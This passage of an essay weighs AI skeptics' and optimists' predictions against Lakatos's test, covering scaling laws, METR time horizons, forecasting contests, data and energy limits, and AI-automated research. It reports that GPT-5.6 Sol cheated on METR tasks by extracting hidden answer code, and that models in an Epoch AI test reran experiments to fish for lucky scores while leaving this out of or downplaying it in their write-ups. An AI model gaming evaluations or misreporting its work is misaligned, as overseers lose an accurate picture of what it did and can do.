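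The researchers set no date, but the result was surprising because a program stronger than every human seemed unlikely to have a weakness that an amateur could exploit. It also counts for more than a list of odd mistakes would, because the team set out to test whether superhuman play could hide such a weakness and could easily have found none. The result limits how far anyone should trust such a program against a determined opponent. It does not show that Go programs had stopped improving, and they remained far better than people in ordinary play.

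Brittleness in general-purpose models has become harder to find. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy, developed from questions that some model had already got wrong. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The average for these five fell to 86 percent when a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of each question.

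A fall of that size need not mean much by itself. If a model has a 97 percent chance of answering correctly and its errors are independent, it has about an 86 percent chance (0.97⁵) of being right five times in a row. But visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. A skeptic who had predicted that models would handle images worse than text would deserve credit for this result, but one who had said only that models make silly mistakes would deserve little, because of how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions.

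### Slow effects

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for slow adoption in their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Each step has its own delays. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rearrange buildings and jobs around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy at a similar pace.

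"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI methods will advance faster than their effects on the economy, so an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not contradict it. This main prediction cannot be confirmed for a long time, although it could fail within a few years if the economy changed abruptly. The paper also predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It sets no dates for these two predictions, though they would be risky if it did.

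Optimists had expected AI's effects to show first in programming. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24 percent, and economists and AI researchers METR consulted expected a cut of nearly 40 percent. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

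Skeptics cited the trial widely, and it did refute a common belief, but no family of skeptics had predicted its result. The slow-adoption core implies that useful tools spread slowly, not that they slow down the people who already use them.

The result did not last long either. METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial appeared to take about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, though neither estimate ruled out no effect. METR suspected that the real gain was larger, because many developers had left out tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Within about a year, some programmers had come to depend on the tools so much that METR had trouble running the experiment, which counts against the view that adoption will be slow everywhere.

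### What a bet on the status quo would have earned

Of the 18 settled dates in Brooks's two tables, 13 are "no earlier than" dates. Someone who knew nothing about robots or cars and answered "not yet" to each of these would have got the same score as Brooks, with 11 hits, one miss and the disputed taxi service. Brooks did better than that person on the other five dates, with four hits, but three of those hits were about academics and journalists discussing the limits of deep learning, and he noted in 2018 that academics were already doing so.

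Predicting that something would happen between two given years would have shown more skill, because such a prediction can fail if the event comes too early or too late. Brooks made only three predictions of this kind in these tables. One is about the next big thing in AI, which he may not have got right. The other two are a city district closed to human drivers, predicted for between 2027 and 2031, and dexterous robot hands, predicted for between 2030 and 2040. He already thinks the city district is in "grave danger" of coming too late.

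A status-quo bettor could still have deserved credit where informed people were betting the other way. The first three of the four questions for a capability claim separate the cases:

| Prediction | Dated? | From a hard core? | Did optimists expect otherwise? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in ten cities, not before 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, many car executives | True |
| Taxi service with free pick-up and drop-off, not before 2032 | Yes | Yes | Yes | False on an ordinary reading |
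| Self-parking garage, not before 2023 | Yes | Loosely | Few were trying | True |
| No AGI in 2025 | Yes | Loosely | Musk, but not most researchers | True |
| Language models still make things up | Yes, yearly | Yes | Few | True |
| Deep learning is hitting a wall | No | Yes | Yes | False |
| Neural networks will not generalise as people do | No | Yes | Many | True in Go |
| AI transforms the economy only over decades | Loosely | Yes | Yes | Undecided |

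The ten-city prediction is the only confirmed one here with a clear yes in all three columns. The predicted weakness in Go programs ranks second, and would have tied for first if someone had put a date on it. Both predictions came from theories about why a system that impresses in a demonstration may disappoint in practice, either because it meets situations unlike its training or because regulation and street conditions limit its use. Neither theory implies that the system will stop improving.

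The fourth question, about what a skeptic predicts after a failure, applies to the two entries marked false. Brooks responded with a new claim about human intervention and profit, which Waymo's accounts may eventually refute. After his prediction of a wall failed, Marcus mainly forecast that flaws would persist, until he made a bet with Brundage that specified ten tasks and a date.

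## Do the optimists' predictions pass the same test?

Lakatos compared programmes with their rivals, so the skeptics' failures matter most if optimists were getting the same questions right. Optimists, like skeptics, belong to several schools. Simon believed in symbolic AI, so his failed ten-year forecasts count against that programme. The optimistic programme that matters now is scaling neural networks, and its proponents have been making precise predictions since 2020.

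### The core of the scaling programme and its additions

The hard core is the assumption that neural networks keep gaining capabilities as developers give them more computing power, without anyone having to build in knowledge of each task. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued for something close to this in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He reviewed the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, and concluded that general methods which exploit more computing power, such as learning and search, prove most effective in the end.

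The protective belt consists of hypotheses about how to use the computing power. At first these were to train larger networks and use more text. Developers have since added better-chosen data, reinforcement learning, and computation at answer time (letting a model reason at length or try a question many times). A skeptic could call all of these additions rescues.

Optimists can most plausibly claim to have predicted the use of more computation at answer time. It is a form of Sutton's "search", and AlphaGo relied on it. In 2021, three years before o1, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and trained a second network to pick the best. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

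Reinforcement learning is a more mixed case. Some optimists thought that predicting text on an ever larger scale would be enough, and their version of the core gave no reason to expect models to need anything else. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from this kind of training had levelled off. For these optimists, reasoning models were at first an ad hoc rescue. That changed with o1, when OpenAI published curves showing that scores in a mathematics competition rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to answer. The curves implied that more of both would help further, and o3's results three months later fit that prediction.

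### What the scaling laws predicted

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. If the model gave probability p to the word, or piece of a word, that actually came next, its loss on that item is −ln p, and its overall loss is the average. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly as a network gets more parameters (its adjustable connection strengths), more data or more computing power. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form:

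L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the model size, the amount of data or the computing power, L∞ is a floor that no amount of scaling removes, and α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. Kaplan and colleagues' basic formulas had no floor. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives their exponent for parameters as about 0.076, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, a cut of about 5 percent. Halving the loss this way would take a network roughly 9,000 times as large.

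By Worrall's standard, a programme gets no credit for fitting a curve to known results. But the curve also predicted how larger models would perform, and when OpenAI trained GPT-3 a few months later, the trend continued for two more orders of magnitude of computing power with only small deviations.

The next step was a correction. Kaplan's team had advised developers to spend most of any extra computing power on larger networks. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters (N) and pieces of training text (D):

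L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains the second term as the loss from having only N parameters. The third is the loss from having only D pieces of text. Hoffmann's team concluded that N and D should grow together, and that the largest models of the day were therefore too big for their data. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had used about as much computing power, with four times as many parameters and a fifth of the text. With Hoffmann's fitted numbers, the formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on nearly every test.

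This revision is about as close to progressive as any in the history of AI. It kept the earlier success, followed from the programme's own method, and predicted that a small model would beat a big one while other laboratories were paying for bigger ones. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in one of Hoffmann's fits, but their corrected version supports much the same advice.

### Why predicting loss is not predicting abilities

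OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, describes a bolder prediction. Researchers fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they used the curve to predict its final loss on some of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate. They also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, and were roughly right except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. OpenAI published these predictions together with the results, so outsiders have only the company's word that the predictions came first.

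Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a given ability may affect only a small part of that text. Chinchilla's lower loss means that it typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 14.4 percent, compared with about 13.6 percent for Gopher. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent and Gopher 60. Nothing in the formula implies that this difference in probability should produce that difference in scores.

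Arithmetic is a clearer example. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got two-digit sums right only about half the time, and the full 175-billion-parameter version got them all right, though the loss had fallen smoothly between the two. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from scoring that counts an answer with one wrong digit as a complete failure. With partial credit, the improvement is often gradual. That is a fair point about how networks learn, but it doesn't help predict when a model will be able to add.

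The GPT-4 report mentions a task on which models had been getting worse as they grew. The models were told how a bet had turned out and had to judge whether it had been wise. GPT-4 reversed the trend, and OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remain hard to predict. So the scaling laws pass Lakatos's test as predictions of loss. To conclude from this that capabilities will keep growing, an optimist must also assume that lower loss brings new abilities. That has usually been true, but it doesn't let anyone predict which abilities will come, or when.

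### METR's time horizons

METR's measure, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced, skips loss and tracks what models can do. METR times human experts on software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for its chance of success:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time an expert needs, β is how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it does not measure how long a model can work alone, and that a model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person.

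In March 2025 METR put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate the best model of April 2026 would have had a horizon of about 3 hours 20 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values METR has published since:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
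| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, so the comparison is rough, but even the low end of the last interval is more than twice what the old trend implied. In METR's current fit, horizons double about every 129 days. The original trend was too slow, and anyone who expected progress to stall in 2025 was much further off.

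People who follow the measure closely have made predictions that were too low and others that were too high. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about half of that within weeks, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had seemed to be good arguments for expecting a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes.

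The measure is now becoming less reliable. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it ignored those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

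Each doubling of the time horizon may also not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the trend look more impressive than it was, but doesn't make the recent part any less impressive.

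In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, with results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models lag where the work calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Epoch AI, a research group, got a similar result when it tested six models on its own everyday work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

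The gap between tidy tasks and real work explains how two commentators could judge the same forecast differently. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI research speeding itself up until machines far surpass people. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says the task lengths it implies at 80 percent reliability are more than 110 times those that OpenAI and Google report from their own use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks events are several months ahead of the scenario, because METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving at about twice their earlier pace.

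Naam compares the length of messy real tasks and Mowshowitz the speed of progress, so both could be right. But the estimate of speed is imprecise. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Readers cannot fully check the estimate, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

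### Radiologists, and dates for general AI

The optimists' best-known failed prediction of the deep-learning era was about radiology. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten.

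Both deadlines have passed. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,200-plus training places in diagnostic radiology, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton made two predictions. The first, that networks would read scans better than doctors, is about capability and follows from the scaling core. By 2021 networks could match radiologists at spotting particular conditions, but a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong, and many networks did worse on scans from hospitals they had not trained on. The second, that hospitals would stop needing radiologists, is about jobs and depends on the extra assumption that the job is mostly reading scans. The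 slow-adoption skeptics would have rejected that assumption, as they did with driverless cars, and they would have been right. Hardly anybody disputes Hinton's revised forecast, that AI and radiologists together will soon interpret most images, so it would give the optimists little support if it came true.

Predicted dates for general AI have done no better. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* contrasts Simon's early optimism with two forecasts from 2024. Elon Musk's forecast, which Marcus offered to bet against, failed at the end of 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected general AI in four or five years, which means 2028 or 2029. In 1993, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave a wider range, predicting that machines would design their own superhuman successors between 2005 and 2030.

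None of these dates follows from a scaling law. The laws predict loss, and nobody knows what loss general AI would require, so a missed date mostly counts against the forecaster rather than the scaling laws. The same rule applied to skeptics' failed guesses that had no theory behind them.

### What neutral forecasters expected

Optimists and skeptics both choose which predictions to remember. Forecasting contests are a useful check because the organisers pick the questions and record every answer.

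Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned one in 2021. Experienced forecasters competed for prizes by predicting the best scores on four benchmarks. The hardest was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9 percent. These were the forecasts for June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
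| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far too low |
| MMLU (examination questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Slightly too low |
| Recognising images altered to fool networks | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too high |

The forecasters expected a score of about 52 percent on MATH in 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected it so soon. Google's Minerva came close to that score in 2022. Progress was slower than the forecasters expected only on altered images, a weakness that skeptics had stressed.

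Minerva is also relevant to whether the scaling programme added better data and answer-time computation just to rescue its predictions. Steinhardt and his colleagues, who created the MATH benchmark, had written in 2021 that simply enlarging models would be an impractical way to solve it if current trends continued. Google trained Minerva on extra mathematical text. It scored 33.6 percent on MATH with one answer per problem, and 50.3 percent when Google sampled many answers and took the most common. Both additions were therefore already improving results in 2022, well before anyone needed them to explain away a slowdown.

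The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, about half of them experts in various fields and the rest "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The institute scored the early questions in 2025. One was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3 percent and the AI experts at 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

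Across this question and three benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and the AI experts gave 24.6 percent. Both groups expected too little progress. But they also expected green hydrogen to get cheaper much faster than it did, so they were not simply cautious about technology.

These results surprised informed people, and few supporters of the scaling programme had predicted them. In February 2022, two well-known AI safety researchers who took rapid progress seriously estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Paul Christiano gave about 8 percent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. The programme's core led people to expect gains in general, but the gains came faster than they expected. The optimists were still less wrong than the skeptics who had expected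 little progress in mathematics.

### Is research on general AI itself degenerating?

Some critics apply Lakatos's test to the goal of general AI. Longmire, an independent researcher, does so at length in a post that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rules on AI-assisted writing. In his account, AGI once meant human-level intelligence, with the Turing test as the benchmark. When chatbots passed informal versions of the test but reasoned badly, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed graded levels of AGI. When models neared the maximum scores on benchmarks and companies struggled to use the systems, OpenAI defined AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. In 2026 four academics argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. Longmire accepts the levels as a legitimate revision because they predicted rising scores. He says the later changes lowered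 the requirements after a disappointment and predicted nothing.

Longmire's chronology is wrong, because OpenAI's definition comes from its 2018 charter, which predates all the disappointments he thinks it was meant to excuse. He also groups a company, a rival company's researchers and four academics into one series, though none of them was revising the others' theory. People who accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts often make the same error.

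Like Korb's lecture, the charge treats a shared goal as a research programme. The scaling laws would still predict the next model's loss if everyone dropped the term "AGI".

Longmire's evidence is also out of date. He relied on the second version of ARC-AGI, where leading models scored about 1 percent, but newer models have since done well on it. He said he would count the optimists' programme as progressive again if AI agents could work on their own for long periods on truly new tasks, and he gave 20 to 25 percent odds of a real surprise from such agents within two years. The proofs of November 2026 meet at least part of that condition, although a mathematician steered the search for one of them.

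The charge of degeneration fits an earlier period better. According to Communications of the ACM, textbook writers stopped mentioning the Turing test and human-like intelligence after the first predictions failed. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook described the field's central goals as making computers more useful and understanding the principles behind intelligence. These goals are sensible, but no result could show that the field had failed to meet them.

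A forecast with a date is still hard to test if its goal is vague. If someone predicts AGI by 2028 without defining it, they can later claim success by choosing an easy definition, while a critic can claim failure by choosing a hard one. Marcus and Brundage avoided this problem by betting on ten listed tasks rather than on AGI.

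## What do today's plateau arguments predict?

Most current arguments for a plateau are based on a predicted shortage of something AI developers need, such as text, electricity or ideas. That makes them easier to check than a claim that machines will never do some task. But a shortage leads to a plateau only if developers cannot make up for it with something else, and several people who have warned of shortages expect that developers can.

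### Running out of text

Developers train language models mainly on public text written by people, and the supply is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated that, if trends continued, training sets would become as large as the whole public stock between 2026 and 2032. It would happen slightly earlier if developers overtrained their models, which means training small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

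Those dates come from a 2024 revision. In the first version, from 2022, the team expected developers to use up high-quality text before 2026. It changed its estimate partly because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages work as well as books and encyclopedias for training models, and that repeating the same text several times in training still helps. The team moved the deadline well before it arrived and gave its reasons, which makes the change less suspicious.

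The revised estimate of the stock is about 300 trillion pieces of text. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a large 2024 model, on about 15 trillion. The formula that Hoffmann's team fitted gives a rough estimate of how much the remaining text would help. Chinchilla's loss was 1.94, of which about 0.16 came from having only 1.4 trillion pieces of text. With 300 trillion, that part would fall to about 0.04. If the formula holds this far beyond the data it was fitted to, developers will have had most of the benefit of more text by the time they run out.

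The best-known version of the argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, who told a conference in December 2024 that training on ever more text would end because there is only one internet. He was not predicting a plateau, and he suggested what might come next, including synthetic data, which is text that models write themselves. Villalobos and colleagues also mention synthetic data, as well as learning from fields where data is plentiful and getting more out of each piece of text.

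In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on synthetic data, the output of earlier models, get steadily worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that this doesn't happen if developers keep the human text and add the synthetic text to it. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem in another way, because a program can check the model's answers and reward only the correct ones. This requires a supply of checkable problems rather than more human text.

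By itself, the argument predicts only that training sets will stop growing with new human text after about 2032. A skeptic could make it riskier by predicting that, once the text is used up, models will stop improving at tasks that no program can check, such as writing fiction. The argument does not depend on any of the older skeptical programmes. Bender and Koller thought text was the wrong material for learning meaning, whereas this argument assumes that text works but that there is too little of it.

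### Chips, electricity and money

In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI asked how long developers could keep enlarging their biggest training runs, which had been growing about fourfold a year in computing power. They looked at electricity, chip production, data and the delays when many chips work together. Electricity was the tightest limit, but they thought the trend could continue until about 2030. A run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by then, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took.

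The International Energy Agency's outlook of November 2026 is consistent with this. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports a projection that the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026) puts data centres' use in 2025 at about 485 terawatt-hours. AI's share of the increase is therefore about 390 terawatt-hours a year, which is a constant draw of about 44 gigawatts, compared with the 6 or so gigawatts that Epoch AI's researchers thought their largest run would need.

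The agency expects the problems to be more local. Grid connections are slow, and chip packaging, memory and power equipment are scarce. Planned projects in places such as Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support, so developers will not build all of them. Doubling in five years means growing about 15 percent a year, while training runs have been growing fourfold a year. Developers can cover part of the gap by using more efficient chips and giving a larger share of their power to a single run, but neither would be enough for long.

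Investors may also stop funding AI before the grid runs short of power. AI-related shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026), the main index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the sell-off to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

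Share prices are poor evidence about capabilities, because competition can hold down profits while the models improve. Revenue has so far grown faster each year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covers. Most of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the average growth rate rises even if neither company speeds up. Two years of eightfold growth would multiply revenue by 64, so the rate has to fall soon even if the industry does well.

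A training run far above 2 × 10²⁹ operations before 2030 would refute the physical version of this argument. The financial version usually lacks a comparable date and number, but people who expect funding to fall could supply them. They could predict, for instance, that the largest companies will spend less on data centres in 2027 than in 2026, and would know within about a year whether they were right. Both versions are close to the slow-adoption family, and neither depends on a claim about what neural networks cannot do.

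### What a tenfold increase in computing power buys

The scaling laws themselves imply diminishing returns. In Hoffmann's formula, loss falls towards a floor of 1.69. If developers always divide their computing power between parameters and text in the best way, the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to

C^(−αβ/(α+β)),

where C is computing power. With Hoffmann's fitted values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is about −0.154. Each tenfold increase in computing power then multiplies the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.154), or 0.70. Starting from Chinchilla, that gives:

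| Computing power | Loss | Typical probability given to the right piece of text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 10 times | 1.86 | 15.5% |
| 100 times | 1.81 | 16.3% |
| 1,000 times | 1.78 | 16.9% |

The third tenfold increase in computing power adds a hundred times as much computing power as the first but lowers the loss by half as much. Marcus's "wall" was partly an argument of this kind, and in theory it looks very strong.

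But returns have been diminishing since before GPT-3, and abilities grew anyway. While the loss fell by small fractions, models went from failing at two-digit sums to helping find the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026. Nobody knows how much ability the next small drop in loss will bring, which is as much a problem for someone predicting a plateau as for an optimist.

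Diminishing returns matter more if computing power also grows more slowly. A tenfold increase takes about 20 months if computing power quadruples each year, but about 40 months if it only doubles. A skeptic who combines the power law with the electricity forecast can therefore make a definite prediction that, some time after 2030, improvements that used to arrive every 20 months will take about twice as long unless researchers find better methods.

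Reinforcement learning also uses compute inefficiently. In ordinary training, every piece of text gives the network a right answer to learn from. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of words and learn only whether the result was correct. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examined OpenAI's published curves. Giving a model about 100 times longer to answer raised its score in a mathematics competition from roughly 20 to 80 percent. By his reading, the same improvement took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

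Developers could afford such multiples at first because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of their spending. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, spending on it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. Josh You of Epoch AI worked this out in May 2025 and thought the fastest growth could last about another year.

That prediction was useful because it had a date, although it concerned computing power and only indirectly what models can do. So far there is little sign of the slowdown in capabilities that a skeptic might infer from it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on several measures of ability, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, though it warns that the same may not be true of tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR's time horizons were still lengthening quickly in 2026. Perhaps developers found ways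 to do reinforcement learning with less compute, or perhaps the slowdown is still to come.

### A missing method

Some critics think that language models lack something that no amount of computing power will supply. They currently cite continual learning most often, meaning the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. Developers fix a model's connection strengths before releasing it, so although the model can use the text it is given and its own notes, its network doesn't change with use. A new employee, by comparison, keeps getting better at the job for months or years.

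Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies brain-like AI, argues that training a network to imitate people, including people who are learning, does not give it a process that keeps changing the network itself. He also doubts that adding reinforcement learning afterwards will provide one. He expects a more brain-like method to overtake language models and to improve very fast once somebody finds it, so he is not skeptical of AI in general.

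Richard Sutton reached a similar conclusion from the optimists' side. His "Bitter Lesson" is close to the core of the scaling programme, but in September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models were a dead end because they learn from what people have written rather than from the consequences of their own actions. He still believes in general methods and more computing power, but he thinks the industry has picked the wrong general method.

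Yann LeCun wants AI systems to learn a model of the physical world, largely from video. In January 2025 he predicted that the current kind of language model would last another three to five years, and that within five nobody sensible would use one as the central part of an AI system. This is a good prediction by Lakatos's standards, because it has a deadline (2030), follows from LeCun's theory and contradicts the plans of nearly every large AI company. At the end of 2026, with three years left, language models are still at the centre of the leading systems. His earlier prediction from the same theory, that no language model would learn what happens to an object on a moving table, failed within about a year.

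Scott Alexander, who won the bet about image generators, replied to arguments of this kind in his 2026 essay "New Paradigms Won't Save You". He points out that AI companies have little reason to look hard for a new method while scaling keeps working. If scaling stopped working, they could all put their researchers on the search at once, and they would probably find a new method if one exists.

This is a strong reply to anyone who expects progress to stop for good, but it doesn't show how long the search would take. Capable researchers in symbolic AI spent decades trying to give machines common sense, and the answer came from a rival approach that many of them had dismissed. The AI companies have far more people and money than symbolic AI ever did. But they wouldn't begin searching in earnest until scaling faltered, and by then they might have less of both because investors would have seen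 it falter and could cut their funding.

There is also a commercial reason why products lack continual learning. Developers replace their models every few months, and each new model is trained on more recent data. If a model kept learning at one company, that company would need its own copy and would have to start the learning over with every upgrade. So the absence of continual learning from products is weak evidence that it is technically hard.

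To test the argument, a critic has to name something a language model with a fixed network will never do. One candidate is matching an experienced employee at a job that takes a person months to learn. Patel, who takes the problem seriously, gave even odds in 2025 that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. Six models failed to meet Epoch AI's standard on its own office work, which fits the argument but also fits the simpler view that the models still have poor judgement.

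Critics can also stretch the phrase "missing method" to cover any success. Kambhampati's group and Chollet had some reason to treat o1 and o3 as more than ordinary language models, but if every improvement counts as a missing method arriving, no result can show that nothing was missing. Critics can avoid this problem by saying in advance which method is missing and which tasks need it, as Byrnes and LeCun partly do.

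The argument draws on different earlier views depending on who makes it. LeCun's version draws on the view, which has a poor record, that text alone cannot teach a model about the world. Marcus's version, in which the missing ingredient is symbols, draws on another view with a poor record. Byrnes's version somewhat resembles Dreyfus's 1992 suggestion that a network might need the layout of a human brain. Sutton's version does not draw on the failed programmes, so we can infer little about it from their failures.

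### Can AI speed up AI research?

Shortages of text, chips and electricity would matter much less if AI could find better methods by itself, since a better method gets more out of the same computer. Skeptics doubt this will happen. They say the models don't have good enough ideas, and that having more ideas won't help much because researchers must test them on computers that are already busy.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested the first doubt for Epoch AI. They chose a training technique from a recent paper that two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen, and asked each model to invent one that worked as well. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time on the kind of chip used to train AI, but no internet access.

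Sol's method gave 35 percent of the human technique's improvement on a generous reading. The figure fell to 15 percent when Owen and Bye accounted for the method slowing down training and excluded gains from repeated runs. Even that smaller improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until they got a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described some of its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up mentioned its repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

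Newer models that had probably read the human paper still did not match it, so the idea was hard to carry out as well as to think of. But this was one task, and Owen and Bye note that the models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

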